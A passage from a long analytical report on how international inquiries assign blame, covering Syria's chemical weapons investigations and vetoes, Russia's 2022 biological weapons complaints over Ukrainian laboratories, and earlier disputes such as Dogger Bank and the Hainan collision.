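On 14 September, two days before Sellström reported on Ghouta, the American secretary of state, John Kerry, and the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, agreed in Geneva on a plan for Syria's chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day. The convention bans making, keeping and using such weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague enforces it. On 27 September the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 2118, which required Syria to give up its arsenal and condemned the Ghouta attack without naming an attacker.

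Agreement was possible partly because President Bashar al-Assad could hand over Syria's chemical weapons while still denying that his army had used them. Removing the weapons also made sense under either version of events. If the army had fired the rockets, it needed to be disarmed, and if rebels had obtained sarin, as Russia maintained, a large stockpile in the middle of a civil war was a danger to Assad as well.

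The threat of force led to a deal where evidence had not, mainly because every party had something to lose without one. President Obama had threatened air strikes, but the British parliament had voted against joining them and Congress looked likely to oppose them too. Assad joined the Chemical Weapons Convention to avoid the strikes (Associated Press, *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026), and Russia protected an ally from attack.

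Syria shipped out about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals in 2014, and other countries destroyed them. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. But the convention relies on a government's own declaration, and Assad's was false. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), inspectors have raised 26 problems with the declaration since 2014 and resolved only seven. Syria declared 26 locations, and the inspectors have information about more than 100 others. Governments could make a deal without settling who was to blame, but they had to rely on declarations from a government that most of them thought was lying.

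### The joint mechanism and the vetoes

From 2014, witnesses reported helicopters dropping cylinders of chlorine, an industrial chemical that states may own but may not use as a weapon. The OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission, but like Sellström's team, it could establish only whether an attack had taken place. In August 2015 the Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to name those responsible. Russia may have found the mechanism easier to accept than the MH17 tribunal because Russia was not the suspect, and because the Islamic State was using chemical weapons too.

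By October 2016 the mechanism had blamed government forces for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State for one attack with sulphur mustard. Russia disputed the findings against Syria but voted to renew the mandate that November. In February 2017 it joined China in vetoing sanctions based on those findings. On 4 April, sarin killed more than 80 people in the rebel-held town of Khan Shaykhun, and three days later the United States fired 59 missiles at the Syrian airbase it held responsible. After the strike, a finding against Syria would also have helped to justify an American attack on Russia's ally.

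The mechanism was due to report on Khan Shaykhun on 26 October 2017, and its mandate ran out on 17 November. The Security Council voted on it six times in all:

| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2015 | Create the mechanism | 15 | 0 | 0 | Passed |
| 17 November 2016 | Renew it for a year | 15 | 0 | 0 | Passed |
| 24 October 2017 | Renew it for a year (American draft) | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russian veto |
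| 16 November 2017 | Renew it for a year (revised American draft) | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russian veto |
| 16 November 2017 | Renew it and change its methods (Russian draft) | 4 | 7 | 4 | Too few votes |
| 17 November 2017 | Renew it for 30 days (Japanese draft) | 12 | 2 | 1 | Russian veto |

Bolivia joined Russia in voting against all three of the vetoed drafts.

The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism* records that at the October meeting the Russian ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, wanted to read the investigators' report before voting on their mandate. That would have made their jobs depend on their conclusions. Two days later the investigators blamed Syria for the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun and the Islamic State for a mustard attack. Some of the best evidence against Syria came from the stockpile that it surrendered in 2014 under the deal it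 had signed in 2013. The investigators compared samples from that stockpile with the sarin used at Khan Shaykhun and found that the sarin's makers had most likely used a precursor from the stockpile.

Russia's draft of 16 November would have expressed regret that the investigators had not visited attack sites or kept a full chain of custody for the evidence, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions on Extending Mandate*. The criticism had some merit. The investigators had not gone to Khan Shaykhun because they considered it too dangerous. They also acknowledged that hospital records showed 57 patients arriving before the time of the attack, which could have meant staging or merely bad record-keeping in the chaos. Egypt wanted more field visits, and Ethiopia doubted some of the conclusions, though both voted for at least one of the drafts that Russia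 vetoed.

The Japanese draft would have given Russia a way to pursue these complaints by extending the mechanism for 30 days and asking the Secretary-General for proposals on its structure and methods within 20. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017) records Nebenzia's reply that the flaws had to be corrected before any extension. If Russia objected only to the mechanism's methods, it gave up an easy chance to improve them.

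### A vote without a veto

After a chemical attack on the town of Douma on 7 April 2018, Russia vetoed an American draft resolution for a new UN investigation. Twelve Security Council members voted for it, two voted against and one abstained. Britain then called a special session of the OPCW's member states, which need a two-thirds majority of those voting when they cannot reach consensus. On 27 June 2018 they voted 82 to 24, a 77% majority, to have the OPCW's own staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria.

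Russia and Syria objected that the convention did not empower the organisation to assign blame and that only the Security Council could do so. But the convention's rules on investigating alleged use already required inspectors to report any information that might identify the origin of a chemical weapon. The June 2018 decision used similar wording, calling for information "potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons.

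The new Investigation and Identification Team started work in June 2019. It reaches a conclusion when it has "reasonable grounds" to believe it, a standard lower than a criminal court's but common among international fact-finding bodies. The team gives its evidence to the OPCW's member states and to a UN body that prepares criminal cases. It cannot convict anyone, or even make a final finding that a state broke the convention.

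In five reports, the team has blamed Syrian forces for six attacks and the Islamic State for one. Its first report, in April 2020, found that a Syrian air force jet had dropped an M4000 sarin bomb near the village of Ltamenah in March 2017 (Al-Bab, 2020). Assad's government dismissed the second report, on a chlorine attack in the town of Saraqib, as "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. In April 2021, nine days after that report, the OPCW's members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights, including its right to vote.

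### The argument over Douma

Douma was the most disputed of these cases. The OPCW's fact-finders did not reach the site until two weeks after the attack, when government and Russian forces controlled the town, and Syria did not let them take away the two gas cylinders found there. In 2021 Syria told the OPCW that an Israeli air strike had destroyed both.

In January 2023 the identification team concluded that at least one helicopter of the Tiger Forces, an elite Syrian unit, had dropped the chlorine cylinders on two apartment buildings. The gas killed 43 people whom the team could name, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. The team drew on 66 witness statements, data from 70 samples, and computer models of how the cylinders landed and the gas spread.

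Two former OPCW inspectors had already contested the organisation's work on Douma. In an internal assessment leaked in 2019, the engineer Ian Henderson wrote that the cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from the air. Brendan Whelan complained that the fact-finders had suppressed the opinion of toxicologists whom he and two colleagues had consulted in Germany in June 2018. Transcend's *‘Highly Protected’*, a reprint of an article by one of the OPCW's critics, says that those experts ruled out chlorine as the cause of death and that the fact-finders' final report omitted the meeting from its timeline.

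Investigators the OPCW appointed to look into the leaks replied in 2020 that Henderson had not belonged to the fact-finding team and that Whelan had left before most of the analysis took place. This reply addressed what the two men knew more than the arguments they made. The identification team did more to address those arguments. It examined the theory that someone had staged the attack and found nothing to support it. It also consulted another toxicologist, who judged the victims' symptoms to be consistent overall with chlorine.

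Critics can fairly ask why the fact-finders never mentioned the German consultation, and why the later toxicologist remains anonymous. But one disputed medical opinion doesn't explain how somebody staging the attack could have carried a heavy cylinder up to a roof under bombardment, killed 43 people in some other way or brought their bodies to the building, and left no trace.

### After Assad

Assad fled on 8 December 2024. Two months later the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, received the OPCW's director-general in Damascus, along with a member of the identification team, which Assad's officials had never let into the country. Around the same time, medics who had publicly denied a chemical attack in Douma told the news agency AFP that the old government had forced them to lie. Al-Sharaa had fought Assad, so witnesses might now say what they think he wants to hear. Still, the medics withdrew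 testimony that Syria and Russia had relied on in 2018.

In January 2026 the team published its first report prepared with help from Damascus, on a chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita in October 2016. According to OPCW (2026), the team reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and its experts simulated over 40,000 trajectories for one cylinder. Security and logistical problems kept the team from visiting the town. The OPCW had held the cylinder since April 2017, so the team could run tests that were impossible on the lost Douma cylinders. It found corrosion concentrated near the ruptured top, as expected if a corrosive gas had escaped there.

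The team also argued that the attack had not been staged. The Kafr Zeita cylinder had been fitted in a metal cradle with three fins, a design nobody had recorded before, and Syrian forces used the same design in later attacks. Someone staging an attack would have copied an existing weapon, since they could not have known which design the army would adopt next. The team was also careful with evidence that supported its case. It was given recordings said to be of the pilot talking to Hama airbase, but could not authenticate them.

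In May 2026 inspectors visited undeclared sites and found dozens of bombs and rockets. Some bombs matched those used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and some rockets were of the type that hit Ghouta, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. AWP's *Zahlreiche Chemiewaffenbestände in Syrien entdeckt* reported that the weapons were found around Hama, Homs and Latakia, in areas that had been strongholds of the old government. Syria has arrested 18 people. In August it destroyed 42 of the aerial bombs under OPCW supervision, and by November it had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

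This evidence has confirmed that Assad's declaration was false and has not overturned any earlier finding. It is also good evidence about the attacks, because the team had named the M4000 bomb in 2020 without entering Syria. But a matching rocket only shows who owned that kind of weapon, which doesn't establish who fired it on a particular night. Evidence has also gone missing since Assad fell, and the authorities are investigating the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from a site near Aleppo.

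No international body has formally assigned blame for the Ghouta attack. The joint mechanism and the identification team could investigate only cases confirmed by the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, which was not created until 2014, after the attack. A UN human rights commission came closest that year, saying the perpetrators had probably had access to the Syrian army's stockpile. French judges have issued warrants for Assad's arrest over the attack, but he lives in Russia.

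Russia's view of the OPCW has not changed. When the Security Council discussed the new finds, the Russian delegate said that the organisation had compromised itself long ago, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Syria's representative called the finds a "decisive turning point", although in 2021 Damascus had called the same team's work a fabrication. The team's methods and standard of proof had stayed the same, so Syria's position changed because its government did. By October 2026 the OPCW had restored Syria's rights, and Britain welcomed the decision in the FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

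### Cheonan, Salisbury and Nord Stream

Other inquiries had different sponsors and terms, and every one of them met with rejection from somebody.

| Event | Who appointed the inquiry | What it could decide | Access | Who rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinking of the South Korean warship *Cheonan*, 2010 | South Korea, with experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden | Cause and culprit | The wreck and the seabed, but nothing in North Korea | North Korea; China and Russia did not endorse it |
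| Poisoning of Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, 2018 | The OPCW, at Britain's request | The chemical, but not its source | Victims' blood and the sites in Salisbury | Russia |
| Sabotage of the Nord Stream gas pipelines, 2022 | Denmark, Sweden and Germany, separately | Criminal responsibility | The seabed and evidence in Germany | Russia; Ukraine denied any state role |

The South Korean warship *Cheonan* sank on 26 March 2010, killing 46 sailors. Investigators recovered parts of a torpedo from the seabed and matched them to a North Korean model. North Korea offered to send its own inspectors to examine the evidence, but South Korea refused. Sweden was the most neutral participant in the investigation, so its agreement mattered most, but it endorsed only the parts of the report that its own experts had worked on. A separate group that did not include Sweden concluded that North Korea was responsible.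 On 9 July 2010 the Security Council condemned the sinking and noted both that finding and North Korea's denial, but blamed no one. North Korea's ambassador called this a diplomatic victory.

After the attack on Skripal, a former Russian double agent, Britain asked the OPCW to identify the poison. Its laboratories confirmed Britain's finding that it was a Novichok nerve agent. Russia demanded a joint investigation instead, but the OPCW's Executive Council rejected this on 4 April 2018, with 6 votes for, 15 against and 17 abstentions. Nine days later, Dutch intelligence caught four GRU officers next to the OPCW's headquarters, in a parked car with equipment for hacking its wireless network.

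Lavrov then claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found a different substance in the Salisbury samples. The OPCW explained that the substance came from a control sample, which it sends to laboratories to test their accuracy. An accused government can therefore exploit even an inquiry's routine safeguards. Yet in November 2019 the OPCW's members, including Russia and Britain, decided by consensus to add Novichok agents to the convention's list of the most tightly controlled chemicals. As in 2013, the agreement did not assign blame.

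Explosions ruptured the Nord Stream pipelines between Russia and Germany in September 2022. The Danish, Swedish and German authorities refused to let Russia take part in their inquiries, and Russia asked the Security Council for an international commission. On 27 March 2023 only Brazil, China and Russia voted for the draft, which needed nine votes. The other 12 members abstained, and many of them said that the national inquiries should finish first.

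Sweden and Denmark closed their inquiries into the Nord Stream explosions in February 2024, but Germany continued its own, even though the suspects came from a country the West supports. German prosecutors believe a group of Ukrainians sailed to the site on a hired yacht. In October 2025 a Polish court refused to extradite one suspect, after Poland's prime minister had said that extradition was not in Poland's interest. Italy handed over another the next month. The case divided Western governments that had resisted Russia's inquiry.

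### What makes governments accept a finding

A government that agrees to an investigation in advance may still reject its findings. Britain and Russia accepted the findings of a commission they had set up together after the Dogger Bank incident of 1904, but Russia voted for the Syrian mechanism twice and then rejected its conclusions. A government finds it easy to consent while it still hopes for a favourable result or no result at all.

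Access improves the evidence but does not persuade the accused government to accept the findings. Assad's government admitted inspectors to Douma and then rejected what they found. In 2021, other governments accepted the identification team's work and suspended Syria's rights, although the team had never been inside the country.

Accused governments often ask to join the inquiry, as Russia did over Salisbury and North Korea did over the *Cheonan*. Letting them join can make an inquiry more acceptable to them but weaken its findings, as happened when the WHO's experts worked jointly with Chinese counterparts on the origin of Covid-19. It is better to include countries outside the dispute. The team that investigated Kafr Zeita drew staff from all five of the OPCW's regional groups.

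Whether investigators reach a finding depends on who can block their work. Russia's veto ended the joint mechanism, but too late to stop the mechanism's last report. Neither Russia nor Syria could stop the OPCW from publishing. A body that decides by majority vote can work despite the accused state's objections, but the outvoted states may then call it partisan.

There are too few cases here for a firm rule, but none of these conditions changed the position of a government that a finding directly harmed. Governments accepted findings that named nobody or that blamed their predecessors. The investigators' independence and access matter more to governments on neither side, such as Egypt and Ethiopia, whose votes decide whether a finding has consequences. These governments may soon face another such decision, because in November 2026 Britain called for the OPCW to identify those responsible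 for using toxic chemicals on the battlefield in Ukraine, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

### An investigator for cyberattacks

Several proposals would create a similar body for cyberattacks. In 2014 researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggested an international council to attribute attacks and adjudicate disputes. In 2017 Microsoft called for an independent organisation, drawing on governments and companies, that would investigate attacks by states and publish the evidence. Microsoft compared it to the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate. In a study commissioned by Microsoft and published the same year, researchers at RAND proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of technical and policy experts, with no government members.

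Leaving governments out would protect the consortium from a veto and from the charge that the accusers were also the judges. But it would also deprive the consortium of the kind of secret intelligence that the American government relied on in the Sony case. Working only from forensic traces, the consortium could have exposed the Olympic Destroyer forgery but might not have identified the GRU as responsible.

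Assad never let the identification team into Syria, whereas a cyber investigator could at least examine the victim's machines without the suspect's permission. But a cyber investigator would be harder to create. The OPCW could act without the Security Council because its members had already signed a treaty that banned an entire class of weapon and set up a conference that could vote on violations. No treaty bans malware, and many of the states that would have to found a cyber body carry out cyberattacks themselves.

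In July 2025, UN members agreed by consensus to create a permanent forum for discussing cybersecurity, even though several of them were publicly accusing each other of hacking. They gave it no power to investigate. A body to investigate cyberattacks might be easier to set up if it started as the UN did in Ghouta, by establishing how an attack worked and whether its traces were genuine, and left others to name the culprit.

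## Russia's biological weapons complaints over laboratories in Ukraine

A government that suspects another of preparing biological weapons cannot call on inspectors like those who worked on Syria. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, but its only permanent staff work in a support office in Geneva, which had three people in 2022. That year Russia used the treaty's complaint procedures to accuse the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Nobody had reported an attack, so the dispute was about what the laboratories were for.

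### Two procedures and no inspectors

Article V commits the treaty's members to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problems that arise. They developed a procedure for this at the treaty's review conferences, held roughly every five years. The Trench's *Maintaining treaty integrity in the face of biological disinformation warfare* (2022) dates the idea of an expert-level consultative meeting to the first conference, in 1980. The next two, in 1986 and 1991, added the rules. Any member can ask for a meeting, and no rule sets how much evidence it must bring. The meeting cannot inspect a site or compel an answer, and because it works by consensus, either side can block a finding.

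Article VI lets a member complain to the UN Security Council. The complaint should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity", but the treaty sets no standard of proof, and nobody checks the evidence before it reaches the Council. If the Council opens an investigation, members must cooperate, though the treaty does not say who would investigate or how. Any of the five permanent members can veto the investigation. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on settling it, but the Council has long neglected that rule.

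The UN Secretary-General can also send experts, as he did to Ghouta, but only to investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons, not a laboratory suspected of preparing them.

Accusations under the Biological Weapons Convention are easy to make and hard to refute because Article I allows states to hold germs and toxins in types and quantities that have a peaceful justification. A sample of anthrax is therefore legal in a laboratory that diagnoses sick cattle but illegal in a weapons programme. An accuser can point to anthrax that a laboratory does hold, and the accused state then has to prove what it is for.

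Neutral inspectors might have helped settle the dispute over Russia's complaints. Governments spent the 1990s negotiating a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have created a system for checking compliance, but the United States rejected it in 2001. In 2022, Washington therefore had to answer Russia without such inspectors.

### What Russia claimed

The laboratories and their American funding were public knowledge. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid former Soviet republics, including Russia, to secure or dismantle the remains of the Soviet weapons programmes. The work in Ukraine rested on a 2005 agreement between the US Department of Defense and the Ukrainian health ministry. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022) cites this agreement as the legal basis for the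 work. The Americans helped Ukrainian laboratories store dangerous germs safely and detect outbreaks. In June 2022 the Pentagon said it had supported 46 laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites there.

*The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) reports that Russia had insinuated for about a decade that this work was sinister. Russia escalated the campaign after invading Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and presented documents that it said came from captured laboratories. In a paper for the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting (2022), it claimed to have more than 2,000 pages showing that research on especially dangerous infections had taken place in 46 laboratories "under control of the US administration". The Pentagon had also given the figure of 46, which suggests that the two governments were describing the same programme.

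Russia made four main arguments:

- The United States had issued a patent that Russia said could be useful in biological warfare.
- Ukrainian laboratories kept cultures of germs that had little to do with the diseases common in Ukraine.
- A Turkish-made Bayraktar drone could carry equipment to spray more than 20 litres of aerosol.
- The money came from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which is part of the Pentagon.

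The second argument was the most relevant, since Article I's ban depends on the types and quantities of agents. But laboratories keep rare germs partly to recognise them when they appear, and a programme to stop dangerous samples from leaking or being stolen will concentrate on the dangerous ones. A patent does not show that anyone has built the invention. A sprayer and a military budget are suspicious only if there is other evidence of a weapon.

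Some of the documents Russia released in March 2022 concerned orders to destroy germ samples as the invasion began. Russia took the orders as a sign of a cover-up. The World Health Organization said it had advised Ukraine to destroy dangerous samples so that fighting would not release them.

On 11 March Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine, and her office repeated this in May and October. In October her deputy added that the UN had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate, so these statements did not rule out a programme.

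*The Ninth BWC Review Conference* (CBW Events, 2022) reported that independent experts familiar with peaceful biological research saw nothing inconsistent with such research in the material Russia had published. Another group accused Russia of exploiting the complexity of the subject. A layperson who reads that a laboratory holds plague bacteria cannot easily tell whether this is alarming.

In March 2022, NATO and G7 governments warned that Russia might be making the accusation to create a pretext for using chemical or biological weapons itself.

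### Five days in Geneva

On 13 June 2022 Russia sent the United States a list of what it called questions. The United States replied ten days later that the list contained only assertions and misreadings of public documents. On 29 June Russia requested a consultative meeting under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention. The meeting opened on 26 August to settle its procedure and resumed from 5 to 9 September. Eighty-nine member states took part, as did Syria, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it.

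Russia presented its case on the first day of substantive discussion, Ukraine and the United States answered over two days, and 42 members then made statements. The sessions were private, but governments published more than 70 of their papers. In *Biological weapon allegations*, the biological weapons specialist Lentzos used these and other statements to work out where each government stood.

| Position | Number of states |
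|---|---|
| Accused the United States and Ukraine of breaking the treaty | 1 (Russia) |
| Supported Russia's use of the procedure and, in most cases, said questions remained | 8 |
| Rejected the allegations | 42 |
| Supported the treaty and its procedures without taking a side | 12 |
| Published no view | 25 |

The eight states in the second row were Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. China went furthest, adding its own questions for the United States, but it never said the United States had broken the treaty. Iran defended Russia's right to call the meeting but did not sign the group's joint statement. Even Syria, which Russia had shielded for years over chemical weapons, said little more than that the Russian presentations were professional.

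The US State Department's *Conclusion of Article V Formal Consultative Meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2022) said that the American delegation had "effectively exposed Russia's disinformation tactics". Russia did not win over any government, but 37 states took no public position and most treaty members did not attend. Some of the silent governments may have agreed with Washington but seen no benefit in saying so during a war.

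The official outcome satisfied neither side. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) states that members welcomed the efforts of Russia, Ukraine and the United States to clarify their positions, and agreed that the consultation had followed the rules. On the substance, it records only that "No consensus was reached regarding the outcome".

### Two votes in favour

In late October Russia took the case to the Security Council in a 310-page submission, the first complaint ever made under Article VI. According to Lentzos, the evidence was the same as in Geneva. An attached draft resolution called for a commission of inquiry made up of the Council's 15 members, including Russia and one of the countries it accused, to report by 30 November. The draft did not specify who would chair the commission, what it would do or how it would obtain information.

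The Council voted on the draft on 2 November 2022. Only Russia and China voted for it, leaving it short of the nine votes it needed. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the ten elected members abstained: Albania, Brazil, Gabon, Ghana, India, Ireland, Kenya, Mexico, Norway and the United Arab Emirates.

Several of the ten governments that abstained on Russia's resolution had already dismissed the allegations. Norway's deputy ambassador, Heimerback (2022), said that her government wanted to avoid a bad precedent and to protect future complaints made in good faith. Norway also objected that Russia had both made the complaint and written the resolution on it. Mexico thought it unrealistic to expect a commission to report within 28 days. India said that members should deal with such matters through consultation and the treaty's own provisions (Permanent Mission of India to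 the UN, *UNSC resolution invoking Article VI of the BWC*, 2022).

Lentzos reads the abstentions as a defence of the treaty, in substance and in procedure. That fits Norway and Ireland well, but it fits others less well, since Ghana, India and Kenya had been non-committal the week before and Gabon had said the allegations deserved an investigation. Some states probably simply wanted to stay out of a quarrel between great powers.

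A well-designed inquiry might have cleared the laboratories, and rejecting this one let Russia keep complaining that nobody had investigated. But 15 diplomats, one of them Russian, probably could not have judged the purpose of dozens of laboratories in four weeks while Russia was invading Ukraine.

### Insects over Korea and Cuba

Two earlier accusations against the United States also involved germs or insects. In February 1952, during the Korean War, North Korea and China accused American forces of dropping insects infected with plague and other diseases. Captured American airmen confessed, then retracted their confessions after their release. A commission of sympathetic scientists, led by the British biochemist Joseph Needham, toured the area, relied largely on Chinese evidence and accepted the charge. The United States proposed an investigation by the International Committee of the Red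 Cross, but China and North Korea refused, and in July the Soviet Union vetoed the proposal in the Security Council.

In 1998 the historian Kathryn Weathersby and the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg published translations of 12 Soviet documents about the affair. In one, from May 1953, the new Soviet leadership told Mao Zedong that the accusations were "fictitious". Others described how officials had faked evidence of infected areas. The translations were based on copies obtained by a Japanese newspaper, and some defenders of the accusations doubt the documents because researchers have not been able to examine the originals. But the detail in the documents makes fabrication unlikely, and the Chinese army's wartime health chief also called the affair a false alarm in a memoir published after his death. If the documents are genuine, the Soviet veto kept out investigators who might have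 exposed a hoax.

China has never publicly withdrawn the accusation, but it signed the Korean armistice in July 1953. The main obstacle in the armistice talks had been the return of prisoners.

Cuba made the only earlier request for a consultative meeting. It said that an American government aircraft had released *Thrips palmi*, a tiny insect that damages crops, while flying over the island in October 1996. The United States replied that the pilot had only released smoke to show another aircraft his position. Members met in August 1997 but could not agree on what had happened. The chairman later blamed the technical complexity of the case and the passage of time. The only officially available documents are a procedural report and his follow-up letter.

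The Cuban dispute did not stop the negotiations on a protocol. They continued for four more years before the United States rejected the text for other reasons, including doubts that inspections would catch cheats.

### Whether false complaints do harm

Lentzos argues that Russia's misuse of the procedures endangers the treaty's credibility. Russia can keep asking for meetings, and each one takes time away from strengthening the treaty. Ireland made a similar complaint in Geneva. Governments that have sat through a groundless case may also treat the next one as propaganda, even if it is well founded.

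Britain rejected Russia's claims but took the procedure seriously. In *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Article 5 Formal Consultative Meeting, September 2022*, its ambassador, Liddle (2022), called the issues central to the treaty and promised to follow the process. This approach had some success. The accused governments had to answer in detail, and states unfriendly to the United States heard the Russian case in full but would not say that it proved a violation. Anyone can now read much of the exchange, whereas the Korean accusation was never tested in this way. Russia did not change its position, but governments in such disputes seldom do, whatever the forum.

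The worry about future complaints is harder to assess because no state has made one since 2022. But the procedures were weak well before then. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of the treaty until the early 1990s, and no state complained to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. In recent years the United States has publicly accused Russia of keeping an offensive programme but has not requested a consultative meeting. The treaty's lack of inspectors and Russia's veto explain this better than any damage Russia did to the procedures in 2022.

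Hearing the complaint did more good than harm, mostly because Russia's evidence was poor. A skilful forgery would have been much more dangerous, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification body that could expose it.

### The talks since 2022

The treaty's ninth review conference opened in Geneva on 28 November 2022, less than four weeks after the vote. Russia interrupted Ukraine's speech four times with points of order and then objected to NATO's speech, which NATO never finished. After another member blocked Russia's candidates for conference posts, Russia left the Eastern European group and declared itself a one-member regional group.

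On the last day, the president of the conference asked whether members could accept the text that reviews the treaty article by article. After many minutes of silence, Russia said that it could not. The conference dropped the text and its political declaration, although earlier conferences had normally adopted both. CBW Events noted that Articles V and VI had been a focus of disagreement after the Ukraine allegations, and found it hard to see how members could have agreed on any statement about Article VI. Disputed blame probably prevented an agreement, although the war would have made a joint political declaration difficult anyway.

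The same conference nevertheless agreed to discuss verification, which members had failed to do since 2001. It created a working group to strengthen the treaty, with 15 days of meetings a year from 2023 to 2026. The Russian accusations may have helped. Arms Control Today (2024) lists them among the events that brought members back to the subject, and several governments had argued in Geneva that a verification system could settle questions like Russia's. The American delegation also spoke favourably of "verification measures", for the first time at a review conference in many years.

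The working group decides by consensus and missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reported that by February 2026 members had agreed that the next review conference, in 2027, should set up a further group on compliance and verification. They disagreed about whether its measures had to be legally binding and which articles it should cover.

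By the end of the August session, delegates had at least informally agreed on 93.5% of the draft report. Most of the remaining disagreements had little to do with Ukraine. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the hardest issue was economic sanctions and export controls, which richer and poorer countries have argued over for decades. Members also disagreed about who may pay into a fund for poorer countries and how much power annual meetings should have. Iran and Russia had raised most of the objections in recent sessions, but the United States also withheld agreement on several points, including the words "legally-binding".

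One issue came directly from the laboratory dispute. At the 2022 conference Russia proposed that members report laboratories their armed forces fund abroad, and in August 2026 it was still pressing the group to consider the idea. Delegates settled the section on such reporting on the last day, after Iran and the United States had both asked for more time to think about it. Like the rest of the draft, the section is provisional until members adopt the whole report.

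The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that if it fails, "the whole process risks imploding". Members would then have to start again without the working group, and the next government to suspect a foreign laboratory would have the same two procedures Russia used.

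## Disputes over blame that were defused or still led to agreement

Delegates in Geneva have negotiated about biological weapons for four years, even though Russia and its critics still disagree about the Ukrainian laboratories. Governments have also got past other disputes over blame, sometimes by settling who was at fault and sometimes by leaving the question open.

### Five admirals in Paris

On the night of 21 October 1904, a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan fired on British trawlers at the Dogger Bank, a fishing ground in the North Sea. The shells sank one boat, killed two fishermen and wounded six. The Russians said they had been shooting at Japanese torpedo boats. Some British newspapers called for war. *Churkin's promise*, in The Conversation, reports that Britain threatened to use the Royal Navy to keep the Russian ships in the Spanish port of Vigo.

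France suggested a commission of inquiry, a procedure that the Hague Convention of 1899 had created for establishing facts. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case* records that Britain and Russia also asked the commission to determine responsibility and the degree of blame. Five admirals, from Britain, Russia, France, the United States and Austria-Hungary, heard the case in Paris, where each side cross-examined the other's witnesses.

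The American ambassador in London sent home the text of the five commissioners' report in *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State* (Choate, 1905). The majority found that no torpedo boats had been nearby, that the firing was unjustifiable, and that the Russian commander, Admiral Rozhestvensky, was responsible. They suspected that his ships had first fired on one of their own cruisers. The Russian commissioner still believed that hostile vessels had provoked the firing but agreed that the trawlers had done nothing wrong. All five declared that their findings did not discredit the admiral's military qualities or his humanity.

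Russia accepted the decision and paid £65,000, about $300,000. It had been ready to pay before the admirals reported. *North Sea Commission*, a cable sent from Paris on 14 February 1905, described the Russian agents as offering to compensate the victims while denying that the admiral was responsible. The dispute was therefore more about honour than money, and the commissioners took care to spare the admiral's honour.

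An article in The Conversation proposed the same model for MH17, with one judge from each country involved and a neutral majority. But Russia in 1904 was already at war with Japan and was in no position to fight the world's strongest navy as well, whereas it faced no such threat after MH17.

### A letter with two readings

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter about 110 km from the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot, Wang Wei. The damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan without permission, and China detained its crew of 24. China said the American plane had swerved into the fighter, and it demanded an apology. The United States said the fighter had flown dangerously close and refused to apologise for a flight in international airspace.

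On 11 April the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, gave China's foreign minister a letter. He wrote that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the plane's landing without verbal clearance. He did not apologise for the surveillance or accept responsibility for the collision. Chinese state media translated his words with a phrase expressing deep apology, while American officials told their own public that they had not apologised. The crew flew home the next day.

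The letter secured the crew's release but settled nothing else. The two governments met to discuss the cause but never agreed on it. American surveillance flights soon resumed, and the two armed forces did not adopt joint rules for encounters between their aircraft until September 2015.

### Waiting a day in Poland

On 15 November 2022 a missile killed two men at a grain facility in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. Russia had fired about a hundred missiles at Ukraine that day, and an attack on Poland, a NATO member, could have drawn the alliance into the war. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, immediately blamed Russia. The Associated Press reported an anonymous American official's claim that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, but withdrew the story the next day.

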